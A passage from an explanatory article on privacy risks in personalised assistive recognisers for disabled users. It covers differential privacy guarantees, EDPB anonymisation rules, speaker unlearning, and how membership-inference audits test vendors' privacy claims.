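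*Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, which defends the use of differential privacy in the US Census, argues that conclusions like this come from knowledge about the population and don't breach anyone's privacy. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, takes nearly the same position. Its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (July 2026) suggest comparing two versions of the published data, one produced with a person's records and one without. If an inference about the person works equally well from both, it doesn't count against the data's anonymity.

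This is close to the comparison in the definition of differential privacy, but a model with a weak guarantee, such as ε = 8, wouldn't necessarily pass the EDPB's test.

In one of the EDPB's examples, somebody reads that green is a popular colour and infers that Connor likes green. The statement about Connor is personal data, though the general one isn't. By the same reasoning, "this applicant probably has Parkinson's" is personal data about the applicant, no matter whose voices trained the detector. Restrictions on who may run a diagnostic model and for what purpose can help protect the applicant. Developers can also build speech recognisers that output a transcript and discard the voice features behind it, so that an app requesting text doesn't also receive clues to a diagnosis.

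### Signs that someone has a disability

Using an assistive recogniser can disclose a disability. According to *Why privacy is particularly crucial for people with disabilities* (2019), by EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, using a cloud service for captioning or image recognition reveals a likely disability to at least the app's developer, the operating system vendor and the network operator. Malicious apps that collect information from other installed apps reveal it to still more parties. This claim is based on how the technology works rather than on measurement, but it is hard to dispute, because even when encryption hides the contents of a request, the network operator still has to know where to deliver it.

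The existence of a personal adapter for dysarthric speech reveals that its user has the impairment, even if nobody can extract a recording from the adapter. Private training can't hide this, because a server has to identify the user before it can load the right one.

Keeping the recogniser on the phone prevents the server and the network operator from seeing that someone uses it. Where a server is necessary, it helps if many people without disabilities use the same one. A connection to an object-finding service is strong evidence of blindness if nine in ten of its users are blind, but reveals very little if the same recogniser runs inside a general camera service where one user in fifty is blind. Developers can also name settings after what they do, such as "speak labels", instead of after a diagnosis, and stop other apps from reading those settings.

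### Pictures, speech and answers in daily use

A recogniser usually takes in far more data when it is used than when it is taught. The four half-minute videos that teach an app to find someone's keys total two minutes. Searching for the keys for 30 seconds a day produces about three hours of video a year, and any search may capture a visitor or an open letter. If the app sends video from these searches to a server, a guarantee about training doesn't cover it.

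The dysarthria app of Huber and colleagues saves the user's corrections along with the sound. These can later become training data, and a model trained on them would need its own privacy guarantee.

Adding noise to each picture before it leaves the phone would not solve the problem. For a guarantee that covers any change to a picture, the noisy version has to look much the same whatever the camera saw. A server that chooses between ten equally likely objects could then be right at most

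e^ε / (e^ε + 9)

of the time, which is 23% at ε = 1. Recognition on the phone avoids this trade-off. If the model is too large for that, the phone can crop the picture before sending it, and the server can delete it after answering. Users do care about such things. In the survey by the American Foundation for the Blind, 75% of disabled respondents preferred a human to a chatbot for technical support involving something like an account number.

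A recognition model's output can reveal as much as the picture it was given. If a phone says "insulin pen" aloud on a bus, everyone within earshot can hear it. The same is true when a phone repeats a dysarthric speaker's request for medicine in a clear synthetic voice. Salha-Galvan and Xu (2026), in *Privacy in Personalized AI Is a System Property*, call it behavioural leakage when others learn something private from a system's personalised outputs or actions. The research they cite shows that outsiders can infer private attributes from recommendations, which is less direct than overhearing a label.

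When an app speaks an object's label aloud, people nearby can hear it. Users can choose a neutral label, such as "blue case", which also protects them if somebody copies the list of labels. Vibration or an earphone keeps the answer private too, although an earphone may block street sounds that a blind person relies on. The app can keep transcripts off the lock screen.

### A lost phone and its backups

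The personal part of a recogniser is small and easy to copy. If a phone stores 768 features per object as four-byte numbers, the prototypes for ten objects take up about 31 kilobytes, less than a typical photograph. An automatic backup could include them without the user noticing. Anyone with a copy of the typed labels could read them, and the earlier work on reconstruction suggests that someone could turn a prototype into a rough picture. If the app also keeps the teaching videos, anyone with access to them could see the objects without reconstructing anything.

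Encrypting the files with a key that stays on the device protects them from a thief who can't unlock the phone, but not from a relative who knows the passcode. Backups need their own encryption, unless the app leaves the personal files out of them. Encryption only restricts access, and the EDPB stresses that it differs from anonymisation because it is reversible by design. The EDPB's list of people who might identify someone includes partners, friends and neighbours, who may have little access to the data but know a lot about the person.

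Deleting the teaching videos once the phone has calculated features from them limits what anyone can find. But when the developer replaces the backbone, the old features no longer match the new ones, so the user has to film everything again.

### Other people in the picture

Suppose Anna and her brother both contribute videos to a shared model, and Anna's partner appears in 30 of hers and 10 of his. A guarantee that covers a single video protects the partner poorly because he appears in 40. A guarantee that covers all of one user's videos is better, but he isn't a user, and he appears in the data of two people who are.

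*It's My Data Too* (2025) models this as a graph in which people are points and each training example links all the people it concerns. "Fixed-graph" differential privacy covers the contents of every example linked to a person but takes the pattern of links as fixed. This would hide what the videos show of Anna's partner but not which videos he is in. *Fully Node-Private Gradient Descent* (2026) aims to protect the pattern as well without losing accuracy. The table assumes that each guarantee has ε = 1 for any change to one unit, and leaves out δ.

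| What the guarantee covers | ε for Anna's partner |
|---|---|
| One video | 40 |
| One user's data | 2 |
| The contents of all examples linked to one person | 1 for what the videos show; no limit for which videos he is in |
| Everything linked to one person, including the links | 1 for both |

The fixed-graph method first selects examples, regardless of their content, so that no person is linked to more than *D* of them. It then adds enough noise to protect any *D* examples. With *D* = 5, a developer could keep only five of the 40 videos in which the partner appears, and only five linked to Anna herself. A shared model with thousands of contributors might still work under these conditions, but a personal model couldn't.

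Deciding which people to link to each piece of data is a harder problem. *It's My Data Too* notes that the method of attribution determines what the guarantee means. If nobody has linked a visitor to a video, the visitor gets only the protection that the video gets. Identifying every visitor would require face recognition or careful labelling, which would create a new record of who was in Anna's home. Under the EDPB's definitions, too, one piece of information can relate to several people and so belong to each of their records.

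Keeping bystanders out of the data is the better measure. An app can extract the object from each frame and discard the rest before it calculates features. *BLINDSPOT* (2025) describes a system that lets bystanders signal their privacy wishes to cameras. This works only if bystanders have a way to signal and the camera's software acts on the signal, and it doesn't help people in existing recordings.

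### Personalisation without training

General AI assistants can adapt to a user without any training. A blind person might attach three photos of her cane to a request and ask the assistant to find it in a fourth. An assistant might also keep a profile which notes that a user has cerebral palsy and means "water" by a particular sound. The model's parameters θ stay the same for everybody. An answer depends on

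*f*(θ, *P*, *x*),

where *P* is the stored profile or the examples in the prompt, and *x* is the new picture or recording. DP-SGD limits how strongly θ depends on the training data. It has no effect on *P*, because the system calculates no gradients from it and simply reads it whenever it answers.

If the training data contained nothing from a user, the model parameters θ have ε = 0 for that user, which is the best possible guarantee. The assistant could still read the user's whole profile aloud to a stranger. Salha-Galvan and Xu describe an assistant that can open a user's calendar, although its model never trained on the user's private data. A user who asks for help planning the morning might then hear about a private doctor's visit, perhaps with other people in the room.

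The Find My Things prototypes work in a similar way, but they are only averages, whereas prompts usually contain the original pictures or words.

A developer could instead add noise to the assistant's answers, but the accuracy limits for private personal models apply to any procedure, including one that reads its examples from a prompt. Each answer also reuses the same examples, so even at ε = 0.1 per answer, the total under simple composition is ε = 10 after 100 questions.

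More practical measures restrict where the profile *P* goes. The assistant can keep it on the device, retrieve only the entries a task requires, and withhold them from connected tools. To find a cane, for example, the assistant needs the photos of the cane but not the note about cerebral palsy.

### Privacy as a property of the whole system

Salha-Galvan and Xu conclude from cases like these that auditing the model, or each component separately, can miss privacy risks in personalised AI. They distinguish four overlapping channels through which private information leaks. The assistive examples in this table are new.

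| Channel | How information escapes | Assistive example |
|---|---|---|
| Data access | The system reads or sends more than the task requires | A search for keys sends a server a frame with a bank letter in it |
| Inference | The system works out a sensitive fact | A transcription service detects signs of Parkinson's disease in a voice |
| Behaviour | Others learn something from the output | A phone announces "insulin pen" on a bus |
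| Composition | Harmless pieces become revealing together | The times of daily searches for a pill box, combined with calendar entries, reveal a course of treatment |

They want audits to follow interactions over time, trace how information flows inside the system, test for inference and revealing behaviour, and weigh privacy against usefulness.

The argument applies well to an assistant with a memory and connected tools. Suppose its model has a strong privacy guarantee, its stored profile is encrypted, and its server deletes every picture. Each part would pass its own check, but someone who repeatedly hears the phone announce a pill box at eight in the morning could still work out when the user takes medicine.

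Tracing data flows is less useful for a small recogniser that runs entirely on a phone, because it has few flows and separate checks of the storage, the output and the camera would catch most problems. The four channels also leave out some of the people at risk. Salha-Galvan and Xu analyse interactions between a user and the system, so a partner who appears in the videos but never uses the app doesn't clearly fit. A stolen phone fits only loosely under data access.

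The paper contains no experiments of its own, and it acknowledges that system audits provide no formal guarantee. An audit can find only the leaks that the auditor thinks to test for, and an outsider may not be able to see the internal flows. Differential privacy covers less, but its guarantee also holds against attacks that nobody has thought of. Salha-Galvan and Xu therefore recommend using both, and warn vendors not to equate "the model is differentially private" with "the system protects the user's privacy".

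### Removing a person from a trained model

A person's influence on a model is easiest to delete when it is stored in a separate file. Deleting a personal head, a set of prototypes or an adapter removes that influence completely, provided no copies remain in backups or on a server. The same is true of a stored profile, although an assistant may already have passed parts of it to other tools.

A shared model mixes everyone's influence in the same parameters. Retraining it without a person's data is the dependable way to remove their influence, but this takes a lot of computation if deletion requests keep arriving. Machine unlearning tries to do the same by adjusting the existing model. *Towards Privacy-Preserving ASR* (Ok, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a speech recogniser trained with 100 speakers from VCTK, a collection of recordings of people reading English sentences aloud. The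 study removed five speakers, kept the other 95, and used eight speakers from outside the 100 for testing.

Their method relies on one of the recogniser's middle layers, which holds a lot of information about who is speaking. They first trained a small classifier on that layer to tell the speakers apart. This gave each recording a position in a "speaker space", where recordings of the same person cluster together. They then found the centres of the five speakers' clusters and adjusted the recogniser to push those speakers' recordings away from them, while still training it to transcribe the other 95 speakers.

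To test the result, they trained an attacker to judge from the recogniser's internal features whether a recording came from a training speaker. A score near 50% is about as good as guessing. The attack used new recordings of the five speakers, so it tested for traces of their voices rather than of particular sentences. The table compares the method with full retraining and with gradient ascent, an older technique that reverses training on the unwanted data.

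| Model | WER, removed speakers | WER, unseen speakers | Attack score, removed speakers | Attack score, remaining speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.90% | 7.69% | 60.1% | 70.4% |
| Retrained without the five | 11.05% | 7.06% | 52.7% | 69.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 99.61% | 6.57% | 64.4% | 78.0% |
| New method | 9.55% | 7.30% | 52.6% | 74.8% |

The new method's attack score almost exactly matched that of full retraining. The method also kept the recogniser usable for the people whose recordings it removed, which matters for a disabled person who wants to withdraw their recordings without giving up the tool. After gradient ascent, the recogniser misrecognised almost every word these people said, and they were still exposed to the attack.

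The result is promising but weak as evidence of deletion. The adjusted model transcribed the five speakers better than a model not trained on them, so it may have kept some of what it learned from them, though with only five speakers the difference could be chance. The attack used a simple linear classifier, and a stronger attack such as LiRA might find traces that it missed. The attack also became more successful against the 95 speakers whose data stayed. Ok and colleagues count a high score on those speakers as a sign that the deletion was confined to the other five, but it also means that the 95 are more exposed. Unusual voices may be harder to remove than the ones in VCTK, because a recogniser has to change more to learn them.

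User-level differential privacy limits each person's influence on the model before anyone asks for deletion. If the guarantee is strong, there is little of that influence to remove later. The developer still has to delete the person's recordings, or the next version of the model will learn from them again.

### When a trained model counts as personal data

A person's right to demand deletion from a model depends partly on whether the model is personal data, because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't apply to anonymous information. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that large language models store no personal data, so people's rights over their data don't extend to the model itself. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) appears to disagree, according to *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models* from the International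 Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP).

The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) holds that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous, and that authorities must assess each one individually. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data about people in its training set, or of obtaining such data through queries, is insignificant. The assessment covers all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

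Some models can't be anonymous because their purpose is to reproduce personal data. The opinion's example is a generative model adapted to one person's recordings so that it can mimic their voice. A personal recogniser differs somewhat because it outputs labels or transcripts, but its labels may be the user's own words for their belongings, and a vendor that stores it under the user's account knows whose it is. Under the 2026 guidelines, information about a person who has already been identified isn't anonymous, so the vendor should assume that the GDPR covers such a model. If the model stays on the phone and the vendor has no realistic way to get it, the question doesn't arise for the vendor.

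A shared model has a better chance. The opinion lists differential privacy among the methods authorities should look for, but it sets no value of ε and treats no single measure as conclusive. According to the opinion, passing tests against known attacks is evidence of resistance only to those attacks.

Under the 2026 draft, a dataset counts as anonymous only if the protection works for every person in it. An attack can succeed by identifying just one person, provided the attacker is confident enough to know which identification is correct. A low average attack score would therefore not be enough to show that a medical model like those of Knolle and colleagues, in which a few patients were almost perfectly detectable, is anonymous. The EDPB also warns against assuming that nobody would be motivated to try. In one of its examples, somebody can infer from a supposedly anonymous dataset that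 Alex belongs to a rowing club. Detecting someone in a collection of disordered speech would work the same way but reveal something far more sensitive.

These rules may still change. Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026) reports that the consultation ran until 30 October 2026. The European Commission has also proposed amending the GDPR so that data would not necessarily count as personal even if it could identify someone. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the member states rejected this in October 2026 and agreed to keep the existing definition. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that they did support an exception for using sensitive data to develop and operate AI systems, with added safeguards. The European Parliament had not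 yet settled its position. For recordings that reveal a speech impairment, the exception could matter more than the definition, because it would affect when a developer may train on them at all.

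## When a stated guarantee is weaker than it looks, and how to test it

A vendor can truthfully state ε = 1 and still protect its users poorly, for example because the guarantee covers only one video frame. A careful reader can spot this problem in the claim itself. The real ε can also be three or four times higher than the vendor believes, because the training code doesn't match the privacy calculation. Finding this error usually takes an inspection of the code or an attack on the model.

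### Large epsilons and missing units

There is no agreed limit on ε. In *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Near and Darais (2023) call ε ≤ 1 a conservative choice that protects people well in most cases. They add that many deployments use values up to 20, but that values near 20 have not always given meaningful protection in experiments. The experts consulted for *We Need a Standard* (2025) named values from 0.001 to 20. Five considered values of 4 or below to be common or ideal, and one said anything above 10 gives basically no privacy.

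Companies often disclose too little for anyone to judge how strong their privacy guarantees are. *Differential Privacy Configurations Comparative Analysis* (2025) found that ε varies more widely in industry than in academic research, and that companies are not open enough about their settings.

The unit of privacy can matter more than ε. According to the blog *Ted is writing things*, Apple collects usage statistics with a daily ε of 2 per person for the types of health data people record and 16 for the websites where they mute videos. Apple documents its guarantees per collection event, and the blog converts them to daily ones using the limit on how many events each device sends per day. A daily guarantee resets each day, so thirty days at ε = 2 come to 60 by simple addition. An app with a similar guarantee could hide one search for a pill box but not the habit of looking for it every day.

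OpenDP's *The Local Model* points out that a "user-level" guarantee may cover an account instead of a person. Someone who teaches a recogniser through separate accounts on a phone and a tablet would then count as two users.

Cyffers (2025) argues in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* that ε being hard to interpret is a poor reason to prefer other defences, and that this complaint leads decision-makers to choose unsafe methods. The argument seems right, though incomplete, because a vendor that relies on deleting names or blurring faces has no comparable number to defend.

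### Delta and the published photograph

Tobaben and colleagues set δ to one divided by the number of training images, which is 0.01 for 100 images. Differential privacy with that δ permits a procedure *M* that publishes one of the images at random.

To see why, let *D* contain 100 images, and let *D*′ be the same collection without a photo of Anna's insulin pen. Given *D*, the procedure publishes that photo with probability 0.01. Otherwise it picks evenly among the other 99 images, just as it would given *D*′. For any set *T* of outputs, therefore,

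Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *T*] ≤ 0.99 · Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *T*] + 0.01 ≤ Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *T*] + 0.01.

The inequality also holds with *D* and *D*′ exchanged, so a vendor could truthfully advertise ε = 0 while publishing somebody's photo every time.

DP-SGD doesn't fail in this way. Its noise produces a curve of valid pairs of ε and δ, and whoever reports the guarantee picks one. Choosing a larger δ gives a smaller ε for the same model. In an example from Near and Darais, one guarantee can be reported as ε = 1.45 with δ = 10⁻² or as ε = 4.39 with δ = 10⁻²⁰. For plain Gaussian noise, ε = 1 at δ = 0.01 is the same guarantee as about ε = 2.1 at δ = 0.00001.

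### Code that shuffles

The usual privacy calculation assumes random sampling, but much real code shuffles the dataset instead, which is faster. Every example is then used exactly once per pass. If all the other examples push the model in one direction, the one batch containing an example that pushes the other way may stand out.

*To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of calculating ε as if training batches were randomly sampled when the data was actually shuffled. The study tested 101 combinations of settings from two well-known papers on private training, one on images and one on language models. In about two thirds of them, a simulated attack showed that the real ε was substantially higher than the calculated one.

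| Training data | Calculated ε | ε is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of places (Places-365) | 7.53 | 13.54 |
| Everyday photographs (CIFAR-10) | 6.24 | 6.39 |
| Film-review sentences (SST-2) | 3.00 | 9.80 |
| Conversations (Persona-Chat) | 2.99 | 11.08 |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 3.00 | 12.73 |

In the last case, the maximum increase in an attacker's odds goes from about 20-fold to at least 340,000-fold. The attack ran on a simplified version of training in which the attacker controlled every example's gradient. Differential privacy is supposed to hold even then, but no real attacker would have so much control.

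Annamalai and colleagues also trained real networks on 10,000 examples, with an attacker who could insert the target's gradient and one other gradient per batch. For a small image classifier with a calculated ε of 1, the attack showed that ε was at least 3.46 with batches of 100. With batches of 1,000, it showed only that ε was at least 0.96, which is consistent with the calculated value.

Small departures from proper shuffling weakened the privacy guarantee further. Some programs shuffle the data only within a limited buffer. With a buffer of 1,000 examples, the actual ε was at least 0.29 when the calculated value was 0.1. Forming the batches first and then shuffling their order raised the actual ε to at least 1.00. The researchers searched public code for files that shuffled and batched data in either order, and found batching before shuffling in about 290 of them, or 2.6%, though the files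 were for ordinary training without privacy protection.

In *Scalable DP-SGD*, Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024) proved that such gaps exist and described an efficient way to sample at random on large datasets. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) reports that many large implementations still use shuffling, and *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) analyses it because it reflects practice. Training a recogniser on one person's few dozen videos can avoid the problem by using every video at every step, as in the earlier ten-object example, because the privacy calculation then doesn't rely on sampling.

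### Tuning and pretraining outside the account

Before training a final model, developers usually try different learning rates, clipping limits and other settings on the same private data. Tobaben and colleagues tried 20 combinations per task, training on 70% of the images and comparing the results on the other 30%. They then trained the final model on all the images with the best settings. Their ε covers only that final run, not the tuning, as in several earlier papers they cite.

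Suppose each of the 21 runs uses plain Gaussian noise with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. If an attacker saw all 21 models, the total privacy loss for an image used in every run would be about ε = 5.6. The real leak is probably much smaller, because the developer publishes only the final model. But the images used to compare the models have no proven protection during tuning, because the developer calculates accuracy on them without noise. A vendor could avoid both problems by choosing its settings on volunteers' recordings, such as those in ORBIT, and using the same settings for everybody.

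The guarantee usually excludes pretraining data too. Tobaben and colleagues assume that the data used to pretrain their backbones is public, so their guarantee covers only the images used for adaptation. But "public" often just means that anyone can download the data. A web photograph may show someone who never agreed to its use, and a voice dataset may include people who would not want a stranger to detect a tremor. *How to DP-fy ML* describes the line between public and private data as blurred and notes that the context in which people reveal information matters.

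For an assistive recogniser, the distinction matters most when the backbone comes from disabled people's recordings. A guarantee of ε = 1 for an adapter does not cover the thousand speakers whose recordings trained the seed model. Using differential privacy in pretraining to protect them can reduce performance. In the chest X-ray experiments described earlier, it lowered the final result by about five percentage points when the later training had ε ≤ 1.

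### A new object every week

Repeated retraining can weaken a privacy guarantee even when the code is correct. Suppose a user teaches an app one new object a week, and each time the app retrains on all the videos so far and shares the new model. Each run has ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 for each video. By simple addition, the guarantee for the first week's videos weakens to ε = 52 and δ = 0.00052 after a year.

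A better calculation is possible if the runs use Gaussian noise. The strength of each run then comes down to one number, μ, which is the most that one video can shift the result divided by the standard deviation of the noise. For ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, μ is about 0.268. After *k* runs it becomes

μ_total = √*k* · μ = √52 × 0.268 ≈ 1.93.

Converting this back at δ = 0.00001 gives a total ε of about 9.6. The table also shows the highest true positive rate any attack could reach at a 1% false positive rate. For Gaussian noise, this is Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.01) + μ_total).

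| Runs that include the video | Total ε, simple addition | Total ε, Gaussian accounting | Most an attack could identify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.0% |
| 4 | 4 | 2.2 | 3.7% |
| 13 | 13 | 4.2 | 8.7% |
| 52 | 52 | 9.6 | 35% |

The last row also shows that a single pair of ε and δ can make a guarantee look too weak. Someone told only that ε is 9.6 would have to assume that an attack could identify 99.99% of the videos, although the true limit is 35%. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and Kaissis, 2025) therefore recommends reporting μ, which the paper found describes DP-SGD almost exactly.

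Each run would need about 7.2 times as much noise for the year's total to be ε = 1. It would be better to train only on the new object's videos each week and leave the rest of the model unchanged. Each video is then used in only one run, and its ε stays at 1 however many objects the user adds. An app that stores a separate average for each object already works this way. If nobody else ever sees the model, the total ε doesn't matter.

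### Several models from the same recordings

A vendor may also train different models on the same data. For example, recordings of disordered speech could be used to train a speech recogniser, a model that identifies the speaker and a tool that grades severity. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Multiplicity to Vulnerability*, studied what happens when an attacker can query several such models, none of them trained with differential privacy.

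They proved that for the best possible attacker, access to another model never makes membership inference harder. How much easier it gets depends on how similar the models' leaks are. If model *i* leaks with strength *w*ᵢ, and ρᵢⱼ is the correlation between the leaks of models *i* and *j*, the amplification is

α = (Σᵢ *w*ᵢ)² / Σᵢ Σⱼ *w*ᵢ*w*ⱼρᵢⱼ.

For three equally leaky models, α is 3 if their leaks are unrelated, 1.5 if every pair of leaks has a correlation of 0.5, and 1 if the leaks are identical. Models for very different tasks should therefore reveal more together than models for similar tasks.

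The experiments also showed that an attack can work better when it combines more models. On one task, the chance that the attack ranked a training example above one not used in training rose from 65.6% with three models to 78.2% with six. On celebrity photographs, adding a model that judged noses to a gender classifier raised this chance by 16 percentage points, while adding a hat detector raised it by less than two. On another collection of faces, the combined attack correctly classified 86.9% of examples, well above the best attack on a single model.

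Differential privacy weakened the combined attack, but the combined attack was still more effective than attacks on single models. Privacy loss also accumulates across models. Three models trained on the same recordings, each with ε = 1, have a total ε of 3 by simple addition and about 1.8 by Gaussian accounting. A vendor that states ε separately for each product understates a contributor's total privacy loss.

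### Auditing a claim by attacking the model

An audit tests a privacy claim by trying to break it. The auditor creates an example that the model is likely to expose, called a canary, such as a video with a deliberately wrong label. The auditor then trains many models, half of them with the canary, and attacks each one to guess whether it was there. The definition of differential privacy limits how often the attack can succeed, so its success rate shows how large ε must be:

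ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR).

The measured rates are estimates, so the auditor replaces the TPR with its lowest plausible value and the FPR with its highest. Suppose an attack flags 300 of 1,000 models trained with the canary and 10 of 1,000 trained without it. The raw rates give an estimated lower bound on ε of 3.4. With 95% confidence intervals, the TPR could be as low as 27.2% and the FPR as high as 1.83%, which reduces the bound to about 2.7. This result refutes a claim of ε = 1 but leaves open whether a claim of ε = 4 is true.

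The number of models also limits what an audit can find. Even if the attack made no mistakes in those 2,000 cases, the lower bound on ε would be only about 5.6, so low values of ε are easier to test than high ones. Annamalai and colleagues needed 5.7 hours on a computing cluster to gather a million observations for one small network, and nearly 39 hours for a larger one.

The same formula can turn an ordinary membership attack into a rough black-box audit, which uses only the model's outputs. The table shows the results for the few-shot image classifiers of Tobaben and colleagues, based on LiRA's success rates at a false positive rate of 1%. It doesn't include confidence intervals.

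| Stated ε | LiRA's true positive rate | ε is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9% | 0.6 |
| 2 | 2.6% | 0.9 |
| 4 | 4.1% | 1.4 |
| 8 | 8.2% | 2.1 |
| No differential privacy | 78.8% | 4.4 |

None of these results contradicts the stated guarantee, although a stronger attack might find more.

Training a large speech model thousands of times takes too much computation. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, 2026) describes audits that insert many canaries into a single training run and count how many the attack finds. This tests the model that the vendor will release, but gives looser bounds than an audit with many runs. Annamalai and colleagues rejected one-run methods for their own work because the results were not tight enough, even with a powerful attacker. Training a small head on a fixed backbone takes little computation, so a vendor could run thousands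 of trials on volunteers' videos. Even a few canaries might spoil a recogniser trained on a real user's collection of 40 videos.

### Why passing proves nothing

The shuffling experiments include a case in which an auditor using only the weaker attack would have approved a false guarantee. When Annamalai and colleagues limited the attacker to inserting the target's own gradient, every measured value was below the calculated ε. The stronger attacker showed that the guarantee was false for the same kind of training.

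The details of an attack can change its result a lot. In a test on images by Brännvall and colleagues, an attack using 64 reference models identified 12.9% of training records at a false positive rate of 1%. With eight reference models, it identified 9.2% or 2.7%, depending on how it estimated the spread of the scores. By the formula above, the lower bound on ε would be 2.6 from the strongest of these results and 1.0 from the weakest. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* tested ten variants of a defence on CIFAR-10. The classifiers' accuracy hardly varied, but the audited lower bound ranged from 0 to 1.37. A bound of 0 means that the audit found no leak, but there may still be one.

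Every test also has a detection limit. A test that wrongly flags one record in 1,000 will flag about one in a collection of that size even when nothing leaks, so a few truly exposed people would not stand out. Brännvall and colleagues want auditors to check their method first on cases with a known leak, then report the smallest leak it can detect and the method's bias and uncertainty. They also recommend testing before the developer deletes the original data, because nobody can repeat the comparison afterwards.

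Jebreel and Sánchez found that the success of the LiRA attack closely follows the ratio of a model's loss (its prediction error) on new examples to its loss on training examples. Developers can use this ratio as a warning sign that takes less computation than LiRA, since they can calculate it without attacking the model. But it is an average, so it cannot show that any particular person is safe.

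### How NIST suggests judging a claim

NIST published the final version of its guidelines in March 2025 (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025). NIST says they should help organisations assess software vendors' claims, such as a promise that nobody can ever re-identify a person in a database. The guidelines offer no simple rule for balancing privacy against usefulness.

The 2023 draft arranges the parts of a guarantee as a pyramid. The top covers the value of ε and the unit of privacy. The middle covers the algorithm, its accuracy and bias, and whether the code is correct. The bottom covers security, data access, trust in the people involved and how the data was collected. Each layer depends on the ones below it, so a small ε does not protect users if someone steals the recordings.

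To check the unit of privacy, the draft suggests writing down two situations an attacker might want to tell apart, such as "Anna taught the app to find an insulin pen" and "Anna did not", and asking whether the two datasets differ by a single unit. A per-video guarantee fails this check if Anna filmed the pen more than once. Near and Darais recommend user-level privacy as the safest default. They also warn against comparing guarantees with different units or values of δ, and against writing custom code for private training when well-tested libraries exist.

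According to Brännvall and colleagues, the final guidelines state that audits cannot prove that a guarantee holds. An audit can find a fault in the code, but showing that the guarantee holds requires a correct proof and code that follows it.

### What a vendor would have to state

A claim such as "we use differential privacy" is too vague for an outsider to check. The table lists the facts an outsider would need, with example entries for a hypothetical speech adapter trained jointly on data from many dysarthric speakers.

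| Fact | A checkable answer |
|---|---|
| What the guarantee covers | The shared adapter; not the backbone, the personal adapters or recordings sent for transcription |
| Unit of privacy | Everything from one person, across all their accounts; adding or removing that person |
| ε and δ for the released model | ε = 1 at δ = 0.00001 |
| Settings behind those values | Gaussian noise with a multiplier of 16.7; 20 steps; every contributor in every step |
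| Software | The name and version of the training library and the privacy accountant |
| Tuning | All settings chosen on a separate public collection |
| Pretraining data | Its sources, whether the speakers consented, and whether they have a guarantee of their own |
| Other uses of the recordings | Four yearly releases so far, with a total ε of 2.2; no other models |
| Who sees unprotected data | The server receives only the encrypted sum of clipped updates |
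| Audit | Who ran it, the attack and its assumptions, the number of canaries and runs, the confidence intervals, and results for the most exposed people |

The ε should describe the model that people receive. The ε of 7.2 in Apple's speech research, for example, describes a hypothetical larger training run.

Anyone with privacy-accounting software can recalculate ε from the noise multiplier, the number of steps and how contributors take part. But confirming that the vendor trained the model with those settings requires its code and training logs, which most vendors would show only to an independent auditor or a regulator.
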